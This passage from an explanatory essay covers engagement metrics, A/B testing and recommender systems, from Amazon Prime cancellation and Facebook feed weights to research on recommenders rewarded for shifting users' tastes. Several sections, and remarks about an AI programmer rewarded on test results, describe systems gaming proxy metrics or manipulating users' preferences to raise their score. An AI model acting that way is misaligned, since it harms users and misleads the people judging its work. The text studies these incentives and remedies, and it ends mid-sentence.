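It also provides automatic refunds of up to $51 for people who joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. In effect, this treats low use as a sign that someone joined by mistake. A company could similarly improve its conversion metric by counting only new members who go on to use what they pay for. That would still count people who enjoy the free shipping without knowing they are paying for it. A company could also raise this metric by persuading people to use a membership they didn't mean to buy. The FTC alleges that Amazon encouraged people who had joined unknowingly to start using their benefits,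 partly to deal with the problem without losing subscribers.

### Retention: value, habit and obstacles

Companies use retention as a measure of lasting value. It should be harder to inflate than conversion because disappointed customers can leave, but people also return out of habit. Someone may open a shopping app at every bus stop, buy nothing, and not miss the app if it disappeared. In the logs, that visit looks the same as one from someone who came for something they needed. A company could send reminders to a random half of its users and compare how often each half returns. This would show how many visits depend on reminders, although some people are glad to get them.

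Subscribers can count as retained without using the service, as long as they keep paying. The FTC alleges that canceling Prime online took four pages and six clicks, with fifteen options to choose from, while joining took one or two clicks. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem, and according to the FTC it measured the process's success by how many cancellations it prevented. Some people who started to cancel but didn't finish used no Prime services for the next 30 days, yet they kept paying and counted as retained. Goodwin's *FTC settles with Amazon over enrollment and cancellation processes for Prime memberships* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that customers who clicked "End Membership" had to confirm three more times. The judge left for trial whether this counted as a simple way to cancel, so it remained open whether the process was unlawful.

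### Measuring change in the users themselves

A product can also change what its users do later, even when the page stays the same. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning on its search pages. Running a longer A/B test wasn't enough, because the immediate effect of a page shifts over several months with the seasons and other updates, and even small shifts can hide the change in the users.

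Their first solution was to show both groups the same page after a long test. Any remaining difference in behavior must then come from what people experienced during the test. Microsoft had treated such lasting effects as contamination, but Google's team set out to measure them. This method gives no result until the test is over, which can take months.

To follow the change as it happened, the team added another group that also saw the new page but contained different users every day. Each morning's users came at random from a large pool that almost always saw the old page. Here is how the comparison works, with invented numbers for a new page that shows 20% more ads:

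| Group, after three months | Page today | Page on earlier days | Clicks per 1,000 ads | Clicks per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users kept on the old page | Old | Old | 30 | 30.0 |
| Users reassigned daily | New | Almost always old | 29 | 34.8 |
| Users kept on the new page | New | New | 24 | 28.8 |

The users reassigned daily and the users kept on the new page see identical pages on the same day. They differ only in what they saw before, so the drop from 29 clicks to 24 comes from a change in the users. That change also reverses the decision on the extra ads, which raise clicks by 16% among people new to the page but lower them by 4% among people who have used it for three months.

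Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, roughly along the curve

change after *t* weeks = final change × (1 − e^(−*kt*)),

where *k*, the speed of learning, was the same for all ten. If users got halfway to the new level in six weeks, a two-week test would capture only about a fifth of the final change.

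People became more willing to click when the ads were good and less willing when they were poor. Linden (2022), in *Focus on the Long-term*, explains that showing more ads brings in more money at first but lowers their average quality, so people look at them less, click less and return less. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited.

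The researchers are Google employees describing Google's own decisions, but their method has some safeguards. They tracked browser cookies rather than people, so the apparent learning might reflect differences in whose cookies last for months. They think this is unlikely, because ad quality predicted the changes and has no obvious connection to cookies. The study measures the average willingness of large groups to click on ads, not whether anyone was better off.

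Each of these studies took about three months, too long for everyday decisions, so the team used them to build a model that predicts a change's long-term effect from ad quality. Google now uses that prediction as part of how it judges short tests. The team checked this proxy metric against long-term results, which Bing could not claim to have done for sessions per user. The check covers only changes like those already studied. The team had few studies to learn from, and several tested similar changes, so the model could look accurate by predicting the effects of near-copies of changes in its data. The effects of page design changes were much harder to predict than those of changes to the number or ranking of ads. An AI rewarded on such a prediction could earn reward for an unfamiliar kind of change that the model wrongly scores as good for users.

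A holdout group is a more direct check. The company keeps a small random share of users on the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. If it withholds a whole year's changes from this group, it can compare their real combined effect with the sum of the individual test results. The shop that launched 52 winning wordings and expected 24% more sales would find that sales had risen only 19%.

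Holdouts are too imprecise to judge most single changes. If a service has 10 million users, half of whom come back, a 1% holdout can reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 percentage points in retention. That may be enough to measure the combined effect of a year's changes, but not the effect of one change worth 0.1 points, and the company can't tell from the comparison which of the year's changes was responsible. A holdout also has the flaws of whatever metric the company uses with it. If the year's changes made an app harder to stop using, the holdout group would visit less often than everyone else, and the company would probably count the difference as a benefit.

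## Recommender systems and their measured effects on people

A/B tests use metrics to choose between versions of a product, and a recommender system uses the same kind of metrics to choose what to show on every screen. It predicts how a person will react to each available item and shows the items with the best predicted reactions first. Facebook's ranking software helps determine what more than two billion people see every day, and researchers have measured some of the effects of such software on its users.

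### How a feed ranks two posts

A large platform has too many posts or videos to score them all carefully for each user, so the software first gathers candidates. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes this step at YouTube, where several programs each pick promising videos out of millions. A separate model then scores and ranks the candidates.

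To score a post on a social network, the model predicts how likely the user is to react in each of several ways, such as liking it or commenting on it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The weights express how much the company values each reaction. At one time Facebook counted an emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, as five likes, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Here is what that weight does to two invented posts competing for the top of someone's feed:

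| | Friend's vacation photo | Angry post about a local election |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 8% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 2% | 6% |
| Score if an emoji counts as one like | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Score if an emoji counts as five likes | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The photo ranks above the angry post when all reactions count equally, but below it under Facebook's weight. The order flips once an emoji counts for more than three likes. The user's tastes and the model's predictions are the same in the last two rows.

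Real scores have many more inputs. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, which summarizes the Washington Post's reporting on internal documents, describes a ranking based on more than 10,000 variables, in which the average post scored a few hundred points and some posts could reach a billion. Facebook employees still choose the weights, and they can test a new weight on a share of users, as a shop tests a new button.

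### Facebook's choice of weights

In early 2018 Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced that its software would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. Staff called the new measure "meaningful social interactions". According to a CNN report published by the television station KEYT and based on internal documents, the measure gave points for likes, comments and even replies to event invitations, and took into account how the people involved knew each other. According to an internal note from 2019, it quickly helped Facebook's engagement problem.

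The Wall Street Journal (2021) quotes an email in which BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti blamed the new ranking for the success of a post about things that white people are "guilty of saying". The post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. A measure that counts comments rewards quarrels as well as friendly conversations. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Nieman Lab cites a 2019 report that found more articles on abortion, religion and guns after the ranking changed, and many pages where "angry" was the most common reaction.

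This evidence shows what did well under the new weights, but it can't separate their effect from that of other events in American politics at the time. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that Facebook defended the change and argued that partisan divisions had a much longer history.

A later decision is better documented because Facebook ran experiments on it. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed.

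In the first test, people saw less of this material, but they also opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", so the team tried a second version that demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

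Facebook used sessions as a guardrail metric here, which removed part of the benefit. Bing had treated sessions per user as a sign of satisfaction, but at Facebook, sessions fell when users saw fewer posts of the kind they condemned. People may return for things they disapprove of, or they may want to read about a massacre while considering the post bad for the world. The model may also have demoted posts they liked. Facebook could not tell from the fall in sessions which of these had happened, and Roose and colleagues don't report how large the fall was. A Facebook spokesman told them that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

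The same article reports that Facebook briefly gave more weight to a secret score that rated news publishers on the quality of their journalism. Mark Zuckerberg agreed to the change several days after the 2020 presidential election. Large mainstream publishers became much more visible, and highly partisan pages became less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but the executive in charge of such measures said the company had never planned to make them permanent.

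### From the next click to the rest of the evening

A ranking based on the user's next reaction to an item doesn't count what the user does afterward. Suppose a user clicks on a prank video 30% of the time, watches for four minutes and leaves. They click on the first part of a documentary 20% of the time, but then watch it for four minutes and its later parts for another ten. Ranking by clicks puts the prank first, although each recommendation of the documentary leads to an average of 0.20 × 14 = 2.8 minutes of viewing, compared with 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 for the prank.

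Reinforcement learning can take those later minutes into account. Chen and colleagues applied an algorithm called REINFORCE to one of YouTube's candidate generators, which learned as follows:

1. A neural network condenses the user's history into a list of numbers, the user's "state".
2. From that state, the model gives each of millions of videos a probability of being its next recommendation.
3. YouTube logs what the user does. Different activities earn different rewards, and a recommended video that the user doesn't click earns zero.
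4. For each recommendation, the software adds up the rewards over the following 4 to 10 hours.
5. Training raises the probability of recommendations that large totals followed.

In symbols, the total for a recommendation at step *t* is

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where each *r* is an immediate reward and *γ*, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each logged recommendation then changes the model's internal settings in proportion to

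*R*ₜ × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*).

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model recommends video *a* to a user in state *s*, and ∇ gives the direction to move the settings to raise that probability. A recommendation with a total of 20 is therefore weighted ten times as heavily as one with a total of 2.

Users can react only to what they are shown, so a mediocre video that YouTube's earlier recommenders showed constantly can collect more reward in the logs than a good one they rarely showed. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten imaginary items worth 1 to 10 points. The old system shows the worst item most often and the best one least often. Their formula implies that a model trained directly on these logs would recommend the best item 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst.

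They correct for this by multiplying each logged example by the ratio of the new model's probability of making that recommendation to the old systems' probability of making it. Rarely shown items then count for more, and in the simulation the model learns to pick the best item every time.

In live tests on YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of picks from outside the old model's favorites. The number of videos people watched rose by 0.53%, with no significant change in viewing time. A second refinement, which accounted for YouTube showing many videos on a page, increased viewing time by 0.85% but reduced the number of videos watched by 0.16%. Without asking users, Chen and colleagues interpret the first result as users "getting more enjoyment" and the second as a better experience, although the number of videos watched rose in one case and fell in the other.

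Both versions in each test used the same reward, so the tests measured the effect of better learning from logs and can't be used to tell how much the longer horizon contributed. That horizon also ended within the day, so a recommendation could get credit for the rest of the evening's viewing, but not for whether the person was still watching YouTube a month later.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method by training a recommender on whole sessions. It still uses only logs, because the model can't try out recommendations on people while it learns. Chen and colleagues adjusted only for the recommendation being scored, although the rewards that followed also depended on what the old system showed next. The newer method multiplies the ratios for several recommendations in a row. If the new model is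 twice as likely as the old one to make each of three successive recommendations, that stretch of the log counts 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much. A few unusual sessions can therefore get enormous weights and dominate the training. Chen and colleagues capped their weights for this reason, and viewing time fell by 0.52% when they loosened the cap.

### Three experiments on real feeds

A company can tell from viewing time whether people kept watching, but someone has to ask them to find out whether a feed changed their opinions. Three teams have done this in randomized experiments in the United States.

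In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, they replaced some consenting users' ranked feeds with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. They recruited around 40,000 volunteers, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

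*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the platform's help. Because X (formerly Twitter) let people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed in the summer of 2023, the researchers could pay 4,965 active users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks. About a quarter of these users had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

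In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed where politically hostile posts appeared in X feeds but otherwise kept X's ranking. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model, which checked each post for eight signs of hostility toward the other party or toward democratic norms, such as support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. For one week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others', while comparison groups saw X's usual order.

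### Effects on time spent

Ranked feeds keep people on a platform longer. Guess and colleagues found that moving people to the chronological feed reduced time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 11% on Instagram. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that 82% of people who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed used the site at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked to the chronological feed lowered a combined measure of engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, but they could not rule out chance.

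These results show the effect of ranking as a whole, not that hostile posts keep people on the platform. When Piccardi and colleagues moved such posts up or down, they found no significant change in sessions, time spent, likes or reposts. The differences in repost rates were in the direction one would expect if hostile posts are engaging, but neither was statistically significant. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they viewed, against 0.52% in the comparison group, and people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%.

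Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement is probably small, but a company might use a stricter definition of small. If the standard deviation of sessions per person roughly equals the mean, an experiment with 364 people per group, about the size of the larger of their two, can reliably detect only a change of about 21% or more. Detecting a 1% change would take 160,000 people per group. The larger experiment could therefore easily have missed the fall in sessions that Facebook found when it tested demoting posts that were "bad for the world". Facebook also demoted different posts on a different platform, so the results don't contradict each other.

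### Effects on what people see

Ranking changes the contents of a feed a great deal, but not in the same direction everywhere.

Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that each of several hundred participants would see in X's chronological feed and in its ranked feed, which favors engaging posts. Posts averaged 2,781 likes in the chronological feed and 13,212 in the ranked one. News organizations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists (27%, compared with 22%) and entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%). Conservative posts made up about 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the ranked one, while the liberal share was 32% and 33%.

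The chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram contained more political posts than the algorithmic feeds, and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the chronological feed also had less uncivil language and more posts from friends with moderate views. X's algorithm promoted political content in 2023 but Facebook's did not in 2020, so neither result applies to feed algorithms in general.

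The differences probably come from each company's choices as well as from its users' tastes. For part of the study by Guess and colleagues, for example, Facebook temporarily boosted reliable publishers, so people with the ordinary ranked feed saw a version that Facebook had deliberately made calmer. Gauthier and colleagues likewise warn that their results depend on the preferences of X's owner, although they cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought it. Their data can't show how much of the conservative tilt came from predicting engagement and how much from other instructions in the ranking software.

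In the three days before they changed anything, Piccardi and colleagues measured how much hostile material X showed participants. Of the posts participants viewed, 32% were about politics or social issues. A third of those, or 10.6% of all posts viewed, were hostile by the researchers' definition. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A ranking that favors engagement could therefore show more hostile posts simply by showing more political ones.

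### Effects on what people believe

Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect on political attitudes or on affective polarization, or dislike of the other party and its supporters. Their sample was large enough to detect an average shift in affective polarization as small as about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move a typical person past roughly 1% of the population. Two related experiments on Facebook, one that removed reposted content and another that reduced posts from like-minded sources, also did not change political attitudes, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess.

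On X, the result depended on the direction of the switch. The table shows the effects in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
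| Low well-being | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Only the first three effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. For example, 25.2% of the people who switched to the ranked feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. The change seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views staying about the same, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

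The zeros in the right-hand column are also informative, because this half of the experiment was more precise. About 3,800 people started on the ranked feed, three times as many as started on the chronological one. That was enough to detect a reversal as large as the shift caused by switching the algorithm on, and there was none.

Gauthier and colleagues propose an explanation for the asymmetry. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, and X still shows people posts from every account they follow after they turn the algorithm off. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change which kinds of accounts people followed. If the explanation is right, the accounts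 people followed because of the algorithm can keep affecting their opinions after they turn it off.

This would also explain why the Facebook study found no effect, since nearly everyone in it had presumably used the ranked feed for years. But people on X had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news, and might have reacted differently for reasons unrelated to the order of the switch. The researchers reweighted the groups to match on such traits and got similar results, but they can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control.

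Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on affective polarization. After a week with fewer hostile posts, people rated their feelings toward the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group did, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week with more hostile posts, the ratings were 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and from −4.8 to −0.2, so the true effects could be nearly twice as large or close to zero. The evidence is stronger because the two experiments were separate and their results went in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicts. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

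In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower. People who saw more hostile posts rated both higher by similar amounts. Feelings of calm and excitement didn't change, and none of the differences in emotion were significant in the survey after the experiment.

The three studies can reach different results on polarization because they changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues removed 91% of the hostile posts from some people's feeds. Replacing a whole feed changes many kinds of content at once, some of which may have opposite effects. The researchers who switched whole feeds on X also found that opinions about current events changed but party loyalty didn't. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from the University of St.Gallen, where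 one of those researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

All of these outcomes are opinions and feelings about politics. None of the experiments tested whether ranking changes what people want from a feed, such as how much they want outrage or longer videos. The closest measurement is of which accounts people chose to follow on X, but ranking may have only introduced them to accounts that suited preferences they already had. The experiments also didn't test whether a platform earns more from people whose views have shifted.

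### From a few weeks to many years

A null result after a few weeks is compatible with a large effect over a decade, because American hostility between the parties has risen slowly. Piccardi and colleagues compare their effect of 2.1 degrees to about three years of the national trend, which is 0.7 degrees a year, or 0.1 degrees in seven weeks. If ranked feeds were responsible for the entire trend and their influence built up steadily, a seven-week experiment would have to detect a difference of 0.1 degrees. At the precision of their study, that would take more than half a million participants. An experiment with 40,000 people could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 degrees or more.

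It is just as compatible with no effect. Hostility between American parties had been growing for decades before ranked feeds existed, and it has not risen consistently in other countries where people use the same platforms. Short experiments can also overstate long-term effects if people get used to a new feed or the effect wears off. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended, so their result doesn't show whether the warmer feelings lasted even a month. Short experiments don't justify assuming that a one-week effect will accumulate over a year or that a null effect will stay null.

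Running an experiment for longer would help detect slow changes in individuals, but not changes that reach everyone at once. When researchers give one person a different feed, that person's friends, newspapers and politicians carry on as before. As BuzzFeed's experience suggests, publishers may learn that arguments do well under a ranking and write more posts to provoke them. Those posts appear in the feeds of both the treatment and comparison groups, so comparing the groups would show no effect even if both had become much angrier.

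In a 2018 experiment, quitting Facebook for a time reduced people's political polarization. Gauthier and colleagues point out that this fits their explanation, because quitting also cuts off the accounts a person follows. But the study's measure of polarization included how often people had seen news that helped them understand the other party's point of view, which quitting Facebook changes directly. The people who quit also still had friends who used Facebook.

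A platform could get closer to an answer by changing the ranking for some entire towns or regions and comparing them with others over several years. Friends and local publishers would then mostly experience the same change. The test would have far fewer units to compare than one that randomizes individuals, since a hundred towns count as a hundred observations, however many people live in them. The platform would also have to keep its ranking the same for years in some places while improving it in others. National publishers and politicians would still respond to the ranking that most of their audience had, so the test would miss part of the effect on society as a whole.

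## When a system gains by changing its users

Stuart Russell claims that systems rewarded for clicks will make users more predictable. His example is political, because he thinks people with extreme views are especially predictable. The claim holds only if a system gets more clicks from people after changing them, which the experiments on real feeds did not measure.

Suppose a news app can show a reader articles about cooking, which she clicks on 20% of the time, or about a political scandal, which she clicks on 15% of the time. Seeing the first scandal article makes her more interested in the scandal, and from then on she clicks on such articles 30% of the time. Ten cooking recommendations earn an average of 2 clicks. Ten scandal recommendations earn 0.15 + 9 × 0.30 = 2.85 clicks on average.

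*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) says that developers have traditionally trained recommenders to predict the next click, though it describes training for long-term engagement as a growing trend. A system trained to improve only its immediate result, called a myopic learner, isn't rewarded for starting a change in its users, but it can reinforce one. It would show the reader cooking, which wins the next click by 20% to 15%, and would never show her the scandal in order to change her. If she got drawn in by chance, however, the app would switch to the scandal at once.

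### Incentives that training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a system's outputs can change its future inputs. For a recommender, the inputs are its users, and they can change in two ways. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and lose moderates, which makes clicks easier to predict even if nobody's interests change. Or the same people may stay and become interested in different things. Such changes are not always bad, since a collision alarm also changes its future inputs when drivers avoid the crashes it predicts.

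They call an incentive *present* when some behavior would improve the system's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would behave that way more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way more often than chance. In the news app, the incentive to draw the reader into the scandal is present, because 2.85 clicks are more than 2, but training on the next click does not reveal it. Training on the total from ten recommendations would reveal it, but the app might still not pursue it if the data were too noisy or if better matching offered larger gains.

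Russell's argument shows that the incentive exists, and the objection is that ordinary training keeps it hidden. But hiding the incentive doesn't prohibit the behavior, and whether it stays hidden depends on the details of training. Krueger and colleagues tested whether a developer could accidentally reveal an incentive without changing the metric.

### A game against one's earlier self

Their main test is a repeated game in which a program either cooperates or defects at each step. Its reward depends on that choice and on its own previous one:

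| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 but lowers the next one by 1. A program that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

The names come from the prisoner's dilemma and can be misleading here, because a program passes the test by defecting. Cooperating means accepting a loss now in exchange for better conditions later, as the news app would by showing the scandal first. The researchers wanted a program that ignores such opportunities.

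They trained programs with REINFORCE, the algorithm that YouTube used, but set *γ*, the weight on later rewards, to 0. These myopic programs almost always learned to defect, as intended.

The researchers then added an outer loop, which compares whole trained systems and keeps the better ones. They used population-based training, which trains many programs side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as learning speed. Each program's score was only its reward on the last step of the interval. The programs still learned only from their immediate rewards, but many populations now cooperated, especially large ones with short intervals.

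In the table, a program that has been cooperating for a while scores 0 and one that has been defecting scores −1/2, so the outer loop tends to copy the cooperator. The loop therefore selects for giving up immediate reward, even though no program in the population gives any weight to future reward.

In a control experiment, Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop, which adjusted the programs to maximize their total reward over a fixed number of steps. The programs cooperated only when that number was greater than one. Population-based training could produce cooperation even with one-step intervals, probably because a program that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated on the previous step too, and so tends to have a higher reward.

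The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. The researchers tested a program that records the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If its previous action were random, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the program mostly repeats itself, so the rewards it records are mostly 0 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting, which can make cooperating look better. In 10 of 30 runs, it kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only from starting conditions the researchers had chosen to encourage it, so the result shows that setting *γ* to 0 doesn't always prevent such failures, but it doesn't show that they are common.

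Another of their tests is closer to Russell's claim. A model guesses two random numbers that each average 0, so its best guess is 0 for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second, the first will be exactly 0 on the next step. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes part of the next task perfectly predictable. Models trained in the ordinary way passed this test, while large populations with the outer loop often failed.

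### The toy news recommender

To find out whether this could matter for recommendations, Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step:

1. A user arrives. Types with more loyalty to the site arrive more often.
2. A small neural network, trained to predict clicks, chooses the top article.
3. The user clicks on an article according to their current interests.
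4. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article rises.

The experiment had 20 trials, each with 20 learners, with and without an outer loop that copied the more accurate learners every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, and both the users' interests and the mix of users shifted faster. Interests also changed more overall.

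More accurate recommenders might shift users more for other reasons, so the researchers also compared learners of equal accuracy. The outer loop produced more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. This suggests that only fairly capable learners could benefit from changing users.

The simulation can't show whether recommendations change real people, because its fourth step assumes they do. It tests only whether the outer loop increases the change. The loop did so only if the site started with a roughly even mix of users and the mix could shift faster than the users' interests.

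Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learning programs between copies of the environment. A program that cooperates in the game then improves conditions for whichever program arrives next, and gains no advantage over it. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news recommender, it did not significantly change how fast or how far users shifted. The researchers think it was unsuitable there because the copies of the site grow different over time and need different recommendations.

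### A/B testing as an outer loop

Extending Krueger and colleagues' result to A/B tests is an inference, because they did not study such tests, but the two processes have the same structure. A company may train each version of its recommender to predict the next click, but it then compares whole versions by what users do over several weeks and keeps the better one. Its experimentation platform keeps each person in the same variant throughout, so each version gets credit for what its users do after it has changed them. Reassigning users every day, as Google did to measure ads blindness, would remove most of that credit, much as context swapping does.

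The length of the test then determines which changes in users count. Imagine that a shopping app replaces its search page with an endless feed. In the first week, purchases fall by 0.5% because people can't find things. The effect then improves by 0.2 percentage points each week as people get into the habit of scrolling:

| Week | Effect on purchases that week | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
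| 1 | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| 2 | −0.3% | −0.4% |
| 4 | +0.1% | −0.2% |
| 6 | +0.5% | 0.0% |
| 8 | +0.9% | +0.2% |

After *n* weeks the average is 0.1*n* − 0.6 percent, so it turns positive after the sixth week. A company would reject the feed after a two-week test but launch it after an eight-week test, even with the same code, users and metric. If it used only the last week's result, as population-based training used only the last step's, it would launch the feed after a four-week test.

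Long tests are a standard remedy for short-term metrics, but they also select for habits, which purchase figures can't distinguish from a better page.

The same applies to an AI programmer rewarded on the test result. If the reward is an average over eight weeks, it includes seven weeks of behavior by people whom the edit has already influenced. The AI can therefore gain by changing users, even though its developer might consider the training myopic because the AI makes one edit and receives one reward. This incentive depends on how long the company measures users, not on how many actions the AI takes.

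An A/B test is a much weaker outer loop than the ones in these experiments. Krueger and colleagues used populations of up to 1,000 programs and found more failures when selection was frequent. The pressure on a company's software to change users is small if the company compares two versions a month, and greater if it runs thousands of tests a year. The feed's eight-week gain would also look like noise in a test with a standard error of 0.2%.

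### Tracing an incentive with a diagram

A developer can look for such incentives before training anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its score, and circles for everything else. In their recommender example, the decision is which posts to show and the score is the number of clicks. The posts affect the score in two ways:

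posts → clicks

posts → user's changed opinions → clicks

The first path is the intended one: people click on posts that suit them. The second passes through their opinions, so the system may have what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive, meaning that it can raise its score by influencing those opinions. They prove that a design can create such an incentive for a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the score. The opinions people held beforehand also affect clicks, and the system might score higher if they had been different, but it has no such incentive for them because no arrow runs to them from the posts.

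The formal definition isolates the effect of the opinions. An incentive to control a variable *X* exists if, for every best possible strategy,

E[*U* with *X* as decision *d* would have made it] ≠ E[*U*],

where *U* is the score and E means the average, given what the system knows when it decides. Suppose a user clicks on 20% of the posts that the best strategy shows her. If other posts had made her angrier, she would click on 25% of those same posts. The posts in front of her are identical in both cases, so the extra five points come entirely from her changed state of mind.

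These diagrams show which incentives may be present, in Krueger and colleagues' sense, not which ones a given training method reveals. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams also can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that someone has to know the arrows in advance. The result also depends on whose decision the diagram describes. If the score is only the next click, a post's effect on later opinions doesn't affect the score. If the decision is a company's choice between two versions, and the score is eight weeks of clicks, there is again a path to the score through the users' opinions.

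*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) notes that the incentive needs two links, one from content to opinions and one from the changed opinions to the score. A developer can't prevent content from influencing people, but can remove the second link. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. In the news app, that model would predict a 15% click rate for every scandal article, no matter how many the reader had already seen. Ten of them would score 1.5 predicted clicks, against 2 for cooking, so the system would no longer gain by drawing her in.

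However, the model must describe the original user. If developers train it on the logs of people who have already read a lot about the scandal, it will predict something closer to 30%, and the reward will again include the effect of changing people. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that developers commonly fit such models to past clicks, and that the recommender can still influence people in a goal-directed way as a result. Everitt and colleagues propose training the model on posts shown individually, so that earlier posts have no effect.

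Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) point out in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that users' tastes may also change for reasons unrelated to the feed. If someone became interested in politics this way, a recommender rewarded according to her old tastes would keep showing her too little political content. To update the model fairly, the developer would have to separate the changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway.

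### Simulating a shift in tastes

Carroll, Russell and colleagues tried to make that separation in a simulation. Each simulated user has a taste, represented as a direction, and values an item more the closer it lies to that direction. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers a selection, the user picks an item, and the user's taste shifts toward tastes they expect future selections to satisfy better. The researchers also built in Russell's mechanism by making users choose less randomly in two regions of taste, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users there.

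They then needed a standard for judging the shifts. One option was to value the items by the tastes users had at the start. But people's tastes also change without a recommender, so the researchers added a second standard, the tastes users would have developed if the system had offered items at random. The penalized system received the sum of three scores as its reward:

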